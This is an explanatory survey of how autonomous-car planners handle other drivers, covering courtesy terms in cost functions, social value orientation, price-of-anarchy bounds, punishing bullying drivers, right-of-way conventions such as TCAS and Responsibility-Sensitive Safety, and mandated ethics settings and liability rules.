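Driving software has traditionally treated other cars as moving obstacles, predicting where they will go and staying out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, pointed out that this makes cars defensive and hard to read, and ignores the fact that a car's movements change what other drivers do. They built a planner that takes those changes into account. It works roughly as follows:

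1. The planner considers a possible plan for the car's next few moments of steering and acceleration.
2. It predicts how a nearby driver would respond, assuming that the driver does whatever best serves the driver's own goals. The researchers estimated those goals from examples of human driving, using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for goals that would make the observed behaviour a sensible choice.
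3. It scores the combined result using the car's own reward function.
4. The car begins the plan with the highest score, and the process starts again.

The car chooses the plan u that maximises R(u, h(u)), where R is the car's reward and h(u) is the driver's predicted response to u.

Suppose the car wants to change lanes and a person is driving slightly behind it in the other lane. If the planner assumes that the person will keep going at the same speed, cutting in looks dangerous, so the car merges behind. If it predicts that the person will brake, cutting in looks safe and saves time. Sadigh and colleagues illustrated both cases in a poster. R counts only outcomes for the car, so the person's braking doesn't affect the score, and the car can end up cutting in without being specifically programmed to.

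The same method can make a car more accommodating. In another case, the car backed up slightly at a junction to get a human driver to go first. A later version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reported that the car was more efficient when it planned around people's responses than when it treated them as moving obstacles.

Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the method as a leader–follower game, in which the car moves first and the person responds. This could go wrong when two cars using the method meet. On the narrow street, if a clash causes a 401-second delay, each planner would predict that the other car will yield to avoid it, so neither would yield. Both would probably detect the conflict and brake when they next updated their plans, but each would still expect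 the other to follow.

### Counting the other driver's inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, warned that cars were going from too conservative to too aggressive as planners improved. Their remedy was to change what the car is trying to achieve. They added a courtesy term to its cost function, the quantity that the planner tries to keep low:

total cost = own cost + λ × courtesy term

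courtesy term = max{0, other driver's cost under the car's plan − other driver's cost in the baseline}

The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily the car counts the inconvenience it causes. At zero, the car is selfish. The inconvenience term can't fall below zero, so the car gets no credit for making the other driver better off than in the baseline. Sun and colleagues based this on the psychological finding that people mind losses more than they value equal gains. They also worried that a car would be too timid if it counted all of the other driver's costs, including those it hadn't caused.

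They tried three baselines:

- **The car is absent.** The other driver has the road free of it.
- **The car only helps.** It does whatever is best for the other driver.
- **The car carries on as before.** It keeps doing what it was already doing, such as holding its speed, and the other driver adapts.

The baseline can decide who goes first, so it works like a right-of-way rule written by the car's own manufacturer. Suppose an AV is already heading into the narrow stretch when a human driver arrives at the other end, and the driver will lose 5 seconds by waiting. If the baseline is a road without the AV, the AV has caused that loss. If the baseline is an AV that carries on, the driver would have lost the 5 seconds anyway, so the courtesy term is zero and the AV can go ahead without penalty. In a simulation with a person turning right into the path of an AV, the AV went first under this baseline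 and slowed down under the other two.

The other simulations used roads and cars at one-tenth scale. When a selfish car changed lanes, it left so small a gap that the person behind had to brake. As λ rose, the gap widened until the person could keep their speed. When the person started out slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them instead. At a junction, the selfish car turned left at once and forced an oncoming driver to brake, while the courteous one waited.

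Sun and colleagues tested a road where an obstacle blocked the AV's lane, so the AV had to borrow the oncoming lane while a third vehicle followed it. With a high enough λ, the AV backed up to block the third vehicle until the oncoming driver had passed. The researchers had made the AV courteous only to the oncoming driver, so the third vehicle's delay did not count. They doubted that this manoeuvre would be practical on real roads, but a company could use the same selectivity to favour its own fleet.

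Sun and colleagues tested whether people drive courteously, using recordings of 153 lane changes on a Californian motorway. They fitted two cost functions, one with a courtesy term and one without, to 100 of the lane changes, then tested both on the other 53. The function with the courtesy term produced paths that were significantly closer to those the drivers had taken and left more room for the car behind. An extra term almost always improves the fit to the training data, so the improvement on the other 53 is better evidence.

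However, this doesn't determine what λ a company should choose. Sun and colleagues noted that human drivers may not be the right model, and suggested that cars might be more courteous than people, especially with no passengers on board. They didn't solve the problem of being courteous to many people at once.

### Leaving other people's plans alone

Two years later, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, defined courtesy as not disturbing what other drivers would have done. Their planner estimates two sets of probabilities for the other driver's actions, p without the car and q with it, and measures the difference between them with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

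D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

The sum covers all the actions the other driver might take. The courtesy reward is e^(−D), which is 1 if the car changes nothing and approaches 0 as the disturbance grows.

For example, suppose a driver on an empty road would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping going and a 10 per cent chance of braking. If the AV's plan changes these to 80 and 20 per cent, the reward is 0.96. If it reverses them, so that the driver has a 90 per cent chance of braking, the reward is 0.17.

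The 2020 version allows for uncertainty about what the other driver will do, whereas the 2018 version assumed a single best response. But the 2020 version measures how much the car changes the other driver's behaviour, rather than how much it harms them. If a car slows to let in a driver who had planned to wait, the change benefits that driver. The 2018 term would not penalise this, but the 2020 term could if the driver would have waited on an empty road.

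Wang and colleagues simulated a car joining a roundabout under three policies. One was designed only to serve the car's own interests, one only to be courteous, and one only to make the other driver's response easy to predict, which the researchers called confidence.

| | Selfish | Courteous | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between the cars (metres) | 8.74 | 10.26 | 5.74 |
| Average time until one car was through (seconds) | 4.63 | 4.38 | 5.24 |

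The courteous car sped up when it was ahead and braked when it was behind or level, which quickly settled which car would go first. Timing stopped when either car got through, so this result doesn't mean the courteous car's own passenger arrived sooner.

Wang and colleagues also estimated which policy real drivers were following in 219 encounters at three roundabouts. At an American roundabout with stop signs, courtesy was dominant 49 per cent of the time among drivers entering and 43 per cent among those already inside, who had the right of way. Among drivers entering another American roundabout, with yield signs, courtesy was dominant 31 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent at a similar German one. They attributed the difference between the American and German drivers to culture, but they had only 25 and 26 encounters from one roundabout in each country, so it may reflect those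 particular roundabouts.

Motives are also hard to infer from movement. The method counts a driver who speeds through the roundabout as courteous, because this clears the way for others, but a driver who was simply in a hurry would look the same.

### Courtesy as an angle

Psychologists describe how people weigh their own rewards against others' as their social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, built it into a driving planner as an angle, φ (phi):

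utility = cos φ × reward to self + sin φ × reward to other

| Angle | Type | What the driver tries to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | Altruistic | The other's reward |
| 45° | Prosocial | The total of both rewards |
| 0° | Egoistic | The driver's own reward |
| −45° | Competitive | The driver's lead over the other |

The weight on the other driver relative to oneself is tan φ, which has much the same role as λ. At 45 degrees, the weight is 1. Unlike the courtesy term, this formula has no baseline, and it can represent a driver who wants others to do badly.

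Their system watches another car, predicts its path for various angles, and picks the angle whose prediction best matches what the car does. They tested it on 92 motorway merges from the collection of recordings that Sun and colleagues used. The baseline was a simple model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles staying in their lanes. Treating everyone as egoistic players in a game reduced the prediction error by 5 per cent from that baseline, using the best fixed angle for each encounter reduced it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle during the encounter reduced it by 25 per cent. Most of the improvement came from allowing for different attitudes to others.

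Merging drivers were more competitive than other drivers. But the same driver's estimated angle could change within seconds. In one merge, a driver looked egoistic at first, then prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, and egoistic again after the other car had moved in. The angle may therefore be a better description of a driver's behavior at that moment than of their character.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises the single angle because it can't distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's welfare, from a selfish one. It also objects that drivers can't see where others are trying to go, so they can take account of another person's safety and comfort but not of that person's goals.

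An AV that estimates other drivers' courtesy can also shift inconvenience onto the courteous ones. In one of Schwarting and colleagues' simulations, an AV waiting to turn left let two egoistic cars pass, then turned in front of an altruistic one that had slowed down. That is sensible for a single turn, but if every AV looks for the most considerate driver to turn in front of, considerate drivers will do most of the waiting.

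### How bad can selfish driving get?

Cars would have little need for courtesy if selfish driving already produced nearly the best joint outcome. Zanardi and colleagues, whose simulated cars learned different orders for crossing a junction, also proved an upper limit on the inefficiency of selfish driving. They measured this inefficiency by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

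In their model, cars compete for patches of road at particular moments. Each car has personal costs, such as time and discomfort, and proximity costs from being near other cars. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each car commits to its whole path at the start and doesn't react along the way.
- The proximity cost of a patch is a polynomial in the number of cars using it, with no negative coefficients. Its highest power is d.
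- Every car's personal cost is at least α (alpha) times its proximity cost, both in every equilibrium and in the best joint outcome.

When d is 1, their formula reduces to:

price of anarchy ≤ (5 + 3α) / (2 + 3α)

If personal costs could be negligible, α is zero and the worst equilibrium costs at most 2.5 times as much as the best outcome. The limit falls to 1.6 if personal costs are at least as large as proximity costs, and to about 1.2 if they are at least four times as large. In that last case, the cars interfere with each other so little that selfishness hardly matters. The limit is also sensitive to d, rising to about 9.6 when d is 2 and α is zero.

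Zanardi and colleagues suggested that if the limit were low enough, cars could be self-interested without estimating how cooperative others are. But a limit of 2.5 still allows a lot of aggression, since the ratio is only 1.8 when every car insists on the narrow street and a clash causes a 4.5-second delay. Like average delay, the ratio also doesn't show whether two fleets take turns or one always waits.

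Selfishness can do more damage when cars choose routes. Sadigh reported that in simulations of parallel roads, the average delay in the worst selfish equilibrium was four times that in the best equilibrium with altruistic AVs. Some of this difference may come from reaching a better equilibrium, not from altruism, since Sadigh also found that the best selfish equilibrium could be far better than the worst.

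### One courteous car and one selfish car

Suppose a clash on the narrow street delays each car by 4.5 seconds, so two selfish cars both insist. We now give car A a courtesy term that counts B's losses equally with A's own (λ = 1). B's losses are measured relative to a street without A. The table shows the losses in seconds, as A counts them.

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | 5 | 9 |
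| A yields | 8 | 5 |

A now prefers to yield if B insists, and to insist if B yields. B is still selfish, so it insists whatever A does, and A yields every time. A's passenger loses 5 seconds instead of 4.5, and B's passenger loses none instead of 4.5.

A's courtesy saves time overall, because A's owner loses half a second and B's owner saves four and a half. But if B's owner also installs a courtesy term with λ = 1 and nothing determines which car should go first, each car insists in 43 per cent of meetings and loses about 3.4 seconds on average. Either owner could then save time by switching back to a selfish car. The selfish car would lose only 1.9 seconds if the other car went on insisting 43 per cent of the time, and nothing if the other car learned to recognise it and yield. In one-off meetings, courtesy is therefore unlikely to survive if owners are free to remove it and care only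 about their own passengers' time.

The amount of courtesy also matters. A weight below one ninth (an angle of about 6 degrees) changes nothing, because A still prefers to insist against an insistent car. With a weight above 4 (about 76 degrees), A yields whatever B does. If both cars have weights that high, they both yield, hesitate and lose 4 seconds each.

When a car loses 401 seconds in a clash, moderate courtesy is much harder to exploit, because the selfish car also has a strong incentive to avoid one. In the mixed equilibrium, a courteous car with λ = 1 loses an average of 3.98 seconds against a selfish car, which loses 4.01. But a car with λ above 4 still yields every time, and a selfish car that can predict this can always go first.

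### Punishing a bully safely

A courteous car might protect itself by treating bullies differently. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for a way to do this without threatening a crash. In game theory, a Stackelberg leader commits to a strategy and the follower responds as well as it can. Their AV is the leader, and it chooses the strategy that earns it the most while keeping the follower's reward at or below a limit, θ (theta):

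maximise V_A(π, M(π)) subject to V_B(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

Here π is the AV's strategy, M(π) is the human driver's best response to it, and V_A and V_B are their expected rewards. The algorithm starts from the possible endings of the game and works backwards. At each position, it records the highest reward the AV can get for each reward the human might receive. When it reaches the start, it picks the best option for the AV that satisfies the limit.

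They applied this to a one-lane bridge, with an AV at one end and a human driver at the other. The human earned 13 cents for crossing, minus one cent for every two seconds taken. In a simplified version of the game, the limit determined what the AV did:

| Limit on the human's reward | What the AV does |
|---|---|
| 12 cents or more | Lets the human go first |
| From 10 to just under 12 cents | Always goes first, as quickly as possible |
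| Below 10 cents | Goes first and waits on the bridge |

With no limit on the human's reward, the AV's best strategy was to bully the human every time. The harshest punishment was to block the bridge forever. Cooper and colleagues chose a limit of 2 cents, which made the AV block the bridge for 18 seconds before finishing its crossing. A person gained only a couple of cents by bullying the AV but could lose about 8 cents or more in the next round.

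In the experiment, each person recruited online played 20 rounds. Whichever car started closer to the bridge had the right of way. For 18 people, the AV always backed off to avoid a collision. For another 37, it also backed off when they bullied it, but punished them in the next round. If they respected its right of way, it went back to cooperating. The AV honked while being bullied and throughout each punishment.

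About 15 per cent of people never bullied the AV. Of those who did, all 16 in the first group bullied it again, while 14 of the 31 who faced punishment did it only once. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016). Most of the other 17 stopped after a few rounds. One wrote that the extra money was "quickly lost in the next round as the car went agonizingly slow".

This is good evidence that people exploit a submissive car when they are paid to, and that mild punishment can discourage them. But the honking may have contributed, because Cooper and colleagues found in informal trials that people didn't understand the car's behaviour without it. On a real bridge, blocking traffic for 18 seconds would also delay the AV's own passenger and everyone queuing behind both cars. Every participant also knew they would meet the same car again.

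### Who meets again?

Cooper and colleagues based their method on the folk theorem, a result in game theory about players who meet repeatedly. The threat of punishment in later meetings can sustain cooperation that would fail in a single meeting, if the players care enough about the future.

The narrow street gives a rough idea of how much is enough. Suppose two cars have been taking turns, a clash costs 4.5 seconds, and it is A's turn to yield. If A insists instead, it loses 4.5 seconds rather than 5, but B will never take turns with it again. Let δ (delta) be the chance, after each meeting, that the two will meet again. A's expected total loss is:

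- from keeping to the agreement, 5/(1 − δ²)
- from breaking it, 4.5/(1 − δ)

Keeping to it is better if δ is more than one ninth, so reciprocity can work even if two cars will probably never meet again, as long as each recognises the other if they do.

Private cars in a large city fall far short of this. If 100,000 cars meet at random, there is a one in 100,000 chance that a driver's next contest is with the same car. A driver who pushes in front of a stranger has almost nothing to fear from that stranger, unless a record such as a karma account follows the car between meetings.

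A robotaxi company is in a different position because its cars share software and usually carry its name. Two companies with large fleets in the same city will meet again within hours, though the same two cars may never do so. Suppose their cars have 100 contests a day. If one company secretly insisted every time and saved a quarter of a second per contest, it would save 175 seconds in a week. If its rival then retaliated for a week by also insisting every time, the first company would lose 1,400 seconds. After 1,000 contests, each company could also estimate the other's rate of yielding to within about 3 percentage points, so it would not have to react to a single incident that might have been a sensor error.

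Retaliation still has risks. If a software fault stops one company's cars from yielding, the other company may mistake this for cheating and retaliate, and both fleets could keep refusing to yield long after the fault is fixed. Retaliation also means that passengers sit through hard stops today so that the company's other passengers can save time later, and someone who rides once a month might reasonably object to that.

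Reputation is less useful to a fleet when it deals with human drivers. People who have pushed in front of one Waymo can expect the next to behave the same way, so a reputation for yielding spreads easily. But the fleet usually can't tell which drivers have pushed in front of its cars before. It could identify them by their number plates, but it would have to keep records of the public's driving. If it retaliated without such records, it would punish people who had done nothing wrong.

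### Courteous cars in mixed traffic

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) simulated human-driven cars and AVs that could each cooperate or not, and could change strategy over repeated lane changes. The share of cooperative vehicles rose when each vehicle interacted with more neighbours and when social contacts were more frequent. The paper suggests that exchanging information, through drivers' social networks or connections between AVs, may encourage cooperation. This fits the idea that anonymity is part of the problem, although the simulated vehicles updated their strategies by a fixed rule.

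A car can more easily be courteous to many road users at once if it considers its effect on traffic as a whole. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) does this by replacing the other driver's reward with marginal social cost, the extra delay that one more vehicle adds to the entire system. The car must then estimate total delay, but it doesn't have to guess what each nearby driver wants.

Altruistic self-driving cars don't always improve traffic, however. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) analysed such cars sharing roads with self-interested human drivers. Adding them could reduce total delay, increase it or leave it unchanged, depending on the network and how delays build up on it. One reason they may not help is that when some of them leave a crowded road to help others, selfish drivers may take their place.

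*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles* compared five courtesy strategies and found that courteous vehicles could benefit too, particularly in heavy traffic. For two of the strategies, courtesy worked better when every vehicle was equally courteous than when the same average level was spread unevenly.

That is an argument for a common minimum level of courtesy, which would also stop companies from gaining an advantage by removing it. If every car on the narrow street with a 4.5-second clash had to weigh others' losses half as heavily as its own, each would insist in two thirds of meetings instead of all of them. The average loss would fall from 4.5 seconds to about 3.6, most of the improvement that full courtesy would bring.

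A regulator would need a way to check that cars met the minimum. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025), a survey of how to judge planners, includes unselfishness as a criterion and defines it as the ability to consider and accommodate other drivers' intentions. A test would have to focus on whether a car accommodates other drivers, because the planner that Sadigh and colleagues built in 2016 also took people's responses into account, but it used its predictions of them to cut in front of people.

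## Which right-of-way rules settle who goes first?

A minimum level of courtesy would make cars less pushy, but two equally courteous cars on a narrow street still need a way to decide which goes first. Almost any signal both can see can decide this, provided each car has reason to follow it when the other does.

### A traffic light for selfish cars

In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann described when players will obey such a signal. An outside device picks a combination of moves at random, with odds that everyone knows, and shows each player its own move. If no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium.

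Suppose a city puts a traffic light on the narrow street. Each time two cars meet, it shows green to one and red to the other, with equal odds for each car. The table gives one car's loss in seconds if the other car obeys the light. As before, P is what each car loses if both insist.

| Light | Insist | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 4 |
| Red | P | 5 |

A car with a green light should go, and one with a red light should wait if it would lose more than 5 seconds in a clash. If a clash would lose each car 401 seconds, both therefore obey the light out of self-interest, without police enforcement. Each car then loses 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.01 seconds when there is no light and both randomise between going and waiting.

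An unfair traffic light can still settle who goes first. If it favours car A in 90 per cent of meetings, A loses half a second on average and B loses 4.5 seconds. B would be better off if the city removed the light, but while the light is there, B is still better off stopping at each red than running it. Whoever sets the signal can therefore favour one company's cars for a long time without giving any car a reason to run a red.

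If good brakes reduce P to 4.5, cars stop obeying the red light, because running it loses them 4.5 seconds and waiting loses them 5. The city then needs a penalty for running the light, but any penalty worth more than half a second is enough. As cars get safer, cities may need to do more to enforce rules that drivers once obeyed for fear of a crash.

### Who got there first?

Most narrow streets have no traffic light, so the cars need a signal that comes from the encounter itself. One candidate is Maynard Smith's rule for animal contests, in which the first to arrive keeps the space. The rule costs nothing to install, and each car goes first about half the time. Drivers in California already use it at four-way stops, where the car on the right goes first in a tie.

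Unlike with a traffic light, each car has to measure the order of arrival for itself, and the two measurements can differ. Suppose the cars disagree in a share d of their meetings. In half of those, both measure themselves as first and clash, and in the other half, both measure themselves as second and hesitate. If each car loses 401 seconds in a clash, the average loss per car is 2.5 + 200d seconds.

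At a disagreement rate of 1 per cent, each car loses 4.5 seconds on average, which is worse than having no rule. The rule also stops being stable at this rate. A car that measures itself as first meets a rival that also insists on going 1 per cent of the time, which makes insisting and yielding equally good choices. If disagreement is more common, the car should yield even when its sensors put it first.

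Real cars would usually notice the conflict and brake, which makes mistakes less harmful and lets the rule tolerate more of them. With P at 9, the rule still holds with disagreement in up to half of all meetings.

Owners can also exploit the rule. One company might count its car as having arrived when its sensors first detect the gap, while a rival counts arrival when its car's front bumper gets there. Even if they agree on a definition, a car gains by speeding up on the approach, so the cars end up competing a few metres earlier, where they are going faster.

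### Turning the duty of care into equations

Engineers have tried to write such rules precisely enough for a machine to follow. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others.

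They wanted a rule that engineers could prove safe, because they thought it hopeless to demonstrate safety through test driving. Human drivers cause about one death per million hours of driving. To show that a car was a thousand times safer, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after every software change. Waymo's 271 million miles are less than 1 per cent of that.

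RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, which you may not take.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered the worst reasonable case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the car behind speeds up until it reacts, and only then brakes. The safe distance is:

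d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are vᵣ and v_f, and ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking expected from the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

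Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with ρ at half a second, a at 2 metres per second squared, b at 5 and B at 8. The rear car covers 7.75 metres before it reacts and another 25.6 metres while braking. The front car takes 14.1 metres to stop. The safe distance is the difference, about 19.3 metres.

A car that falls below the safe distance must brake, after its response time, until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. They extended the approach to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and showed that no collisions would happen if everybody followed the rules. A later introduction, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), states that the proof for one car assumes the other vehicles also act responsibly.

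### How pushy can a lawful car be?

How cautiously a car drives under the formula depends on the parameter values. If a company assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the safe distance in the example shrinks from 19.3 to 14.6 metres. If it allows for the car ahead stopping instantly, the distance grows to over 33 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulators should set these values, because they determine what every driver may assume about others. If companies set their own, one could gain road space over its rivals by choosing optimistic values.

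Even with fixed parameters, RSS deliberately allows some pushing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that a careful car may sometimes affect other road users, because a car that never did would block traffic while it waited for a gap. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) turns this into a sixth rule, that a car changing lanes should not wait forever for a perfect gap. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving, and notes that the boundary between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

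We can find that boundary for a cut-in. Suppose a car travelling at 12 metres per second cuts in front of one travelling at 15. With the original parameters, the safe distance is 24.4 metres. If the slower car moves in 25 metres ahead, it breaks no rule, but the faster car has to brake almost at once. The slower car could do this on every trip. RSS rules out cut-ins that risk a crash, but it has nothing like the courtesy term, which would penalise the slower car for making the other brake.

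The third rule has a similar gap. At a junction, one route may have priority over another, and a car on the lesser route must be able to stop before entering. But a car with priority still can't drive into whatever is in its way. In one of the paper's examples, a car with a green light has to brake for another that has a red light but is stuck in the middle of the junction. A car must also let pedestrians pass if they step into the road at a safe distance, even if they don't have priority.

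This protects people, as any decent rule must. But it also lets someone without priority gain it by moving into the space early enough, which is how pedestrians can take advantage of cautious AVs. The fifth rule makes this even easier because the other car has to avoid a crash if it can, so the intruder gets to go first, though it may be blamed afterwards.

According to *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019), RSS does not define right of way or specify when it passes from one car to another. The paper observes that when no more specific rule applies, human drivers usually give the space to whoever can occupy it faster and more easily. It proposes a first-come, first-served model in which each area has only one owner at a time.

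### Two stopped cars and no priority

RSS helps least on the narrow street. Suppose two cars approach each other at 5 metres per second. With the same parameters, the safe distance between them is 12.7 metres. If they get closer than that, both have to brake to a complete stop. If neither accelerates in the meantime, they stop about 2.7 metres apart.

Once both cars have stopped, RSS does not allow either to move towards the other. Each may back away, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues didn't require either to do so. Two cars that follow the rules perfectly can therefore stay stuck indefinitely. The robotaxis in Austin were stuck like this for a while, though their software may have followed different rules. RSS determines who must brake and who is responsible for a crash, but not who goes first when neither car has priority.

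Ordinary traffic law settles some of these cases. In California, when two vehicles meet on a slope too narrow for both, the one going downhill has to yield and, if necessary, back up to a place where they can pass. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers on single-track roads should likewise give way to vehicles coming uphill whenever they can. Both cars can tell from their own sensors which one is going downhill.

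A rule based on which car is going uphill doesn't help on a flat street, but companies could agree on an arbitrary signal that needs no radio. For instance, the car with the lower number plate could go first on even dates and the one with the higher plate on odd dates. Each car would only have to read the other's plate and know the date, and over time each would get about half the turns. But one company can't make this work alone.

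### How airliners decide who climbs

Airlines have used a rule of this kind since the early 1990s. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is a box on board large airliners that works independently of air traffic control. When two equipped aircraft from different airlines come too close, their boxes agree on opposite manoeuvres:

1. Each box questions the other aircraft's transponder by radio and estimates when the two will be closest.
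2. Typically 15 to 35 seconds before that moment, it compares climbing with descending. It usually picks the direction that would leave more vertical distance between them.
3. It sends the other box a message that rules out the same choice. If it has chosen to climb, the other aircraft must not pass above it.
4. The other box chooses within that limit, so its crew receives an instruction to descend.

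Occasionally, both aircraft's collision-avoidance systems pick the same direction at almost the same moment, before either receives the other's message. The aircraft with the higher 24-bit address then reverses its choice. The address has nothing to do with safety or merit, but it is unique to each aircraft and both can read it.

Avoiding a collision between aircraft is an easier problem than the narrow street. An airline hardly cares whether its aircraft briefly climbs or descends, so it has nothing to gain by cheating. On the street, the car that waits loses 5 seconds and the other loses none, and a tie-break based on a permanent number would make the same car wait every time. Regulators also require large airliners to carry the equipment, and they certify it to a common standard, so an airline can't install a version that always tells its own aircraft to climb.

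### What went wrong over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with a crew of two were flying at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing everybody on board.

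The planes collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Either source of instructions would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. With TCAS, one plane would have climbed and the other descended, and with the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level.

German investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending after TCAS told them to climb, and that the controller had noticed the danger too late. They also found that international rules and airlines' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction came first. The International Civil Aviation Organization later clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. A later version of the software was also better at reversing an instruction when both aircraft are heading the same way.

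Rival fleets could make a similar mistake even if every car obeyed its own rule. Suppose one company's cars yield to whoever arrives first and another's follow the number-plate rule. Because the two rules are unrelated, they pick the same car to go first in only half of all meetings. In a quarter, both cars insist on going first, and in another quarter both yield. If a clash delays each car by 401 seconds, each loses an average of 102.5 seconds per meeting, about 25 times as much as if neither had a rule. The companies would abandon their rules long before delays got that long, but the example shows why they all need the same convention.

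Self-driving cars also need a ranking of authorities. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported in November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car at a junction may receive conflicting instructions, as the Tupolev's crew did. Unlike the crew, the car can apply a ranking the same way every time, if its engineers have written one and it recognises the officer.

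### Should the state choose the setting?

A common rule can fail if owners are free to choose a setting that ignores it. The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made the case for taking that choice away in 2017. They were writing about crashes in which a car can't save everyone and its software determines who is put at risk. In Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, their argument runs roughly as follows:

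- Some owners would choose a moral setting that minimises total harm, and others a selfish one that protects the passengers at any cost.
- Moral owners would realise that selfish ones were taking advantage of them, and would eventually switch.
- Everyone would then be at greater risk than if all had kept the moral setting, which makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma.
- Since no owner can fix this alone, the government should require one setting for all cars, and it should minimise harm to everybody affected.

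The main objection to a mandatory setting, as Bracanović argued, is that it would take a moral decision away from individuals exactly when lives depend on it. A democratic vote wouldn't solve this, because a majority can be wrong. He also objected that the state would be using some people merely as a means of saving others. He rejected selfish personal settings as well, and concluded that cars should have no settings for choosing between lives. *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles* instead proposes an "Ethical Knob" that lets each passenger choose.

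Mandated settings may also deter buyers. In a survey of people in Britain and Japan, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found that fewer respondents would buy a driverless car with any particular mandated setting than one with no setting specified. If AVs prevent most crashes, a rule that deters buyers could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The purchases were hypothetical, though, and robotaxi passengers don't buy the car.

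Gogoll and Müller's rule wouldn't prevent pushy driving, such as cutting in, because it applies only when a crash is unavoidable. But their reasoning fits everyday driving better than the rare emergencies they had in mind. When a clash means losing 4.5 seconds, owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, and they face it many times a day.

The objections are also weaker there. A rule about who waits 5 seconds doesn't trade one life for another, and traffic law has always set such rules without regard to individual drivers' moral views. Companies also can't avoid choosing a setting, since any car that shares a road needs some way to weigh its own delay against other people's. A mandatory minimum for the courtesy term would be one version of Gogoll and Müller's proposal.

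### Making the car at fault pay

Courts could enforce a convention without changing any car's settings. Suppose each car loses 401 seconds in a clash, a rule gives one car priority, and the law makes the other bear both cars' losses if it insists and they clash. If the car with priority insists, the other would lose 802 seconds by insisting too and 5 by yielding. The car with priority would lose nothing by insisting, whatever the other did, because it would receive full compensation. The only equilibrium is therefore for the car with priority to insist and the other to yield.

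The same rule gives the car with priority no reason to avoid a crash it could easily prevent. Money also can't fully compensate for a serious injury. The law therefore has to give each side some reason to take care, and how much care each takes depends on what the other does.

Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, modelled this as a three-level game. A lawmaker chooses how to divide the losses from crashes. An AV manufacturer then decides how much care to build into its cars, and human drivers decide how carefully to drive. Each party weighs the cost of taking care against its expected losses from crashes.

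Research has found that human drivers may become less careful if self-driving cars make the road seem safer, which economists call moral hazard. A well-designed liability rule can counteract this, and it also affects how the manufacturer balances safety against production costs.

For example, suppose close attention costs a driver the equivalent of 10 cents per trip. Among human drivers, it reduces the driver's expected crash losses from 50 cents to 30, so it is worthwhile. Among AVs that avoid most crashes, it reduces them only from 10 cents to 6, so the driver stops bothering. If the law makes careless drivers pay both sides' losses, and those losses are equal, carelessness costs the driver 20 cents and attention is worthwhile again.

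Liability could therefore discourage people from exploiting cautious cars where doing so risks a crash. It does almost nothing about the braking or waiting that pushy driving causes when there is no crash. In principle, the threat of making the party at fault pay compensation for a 4.5-second delay would restore obedience to right-of-way rules, but nobody sues over so short a delay.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

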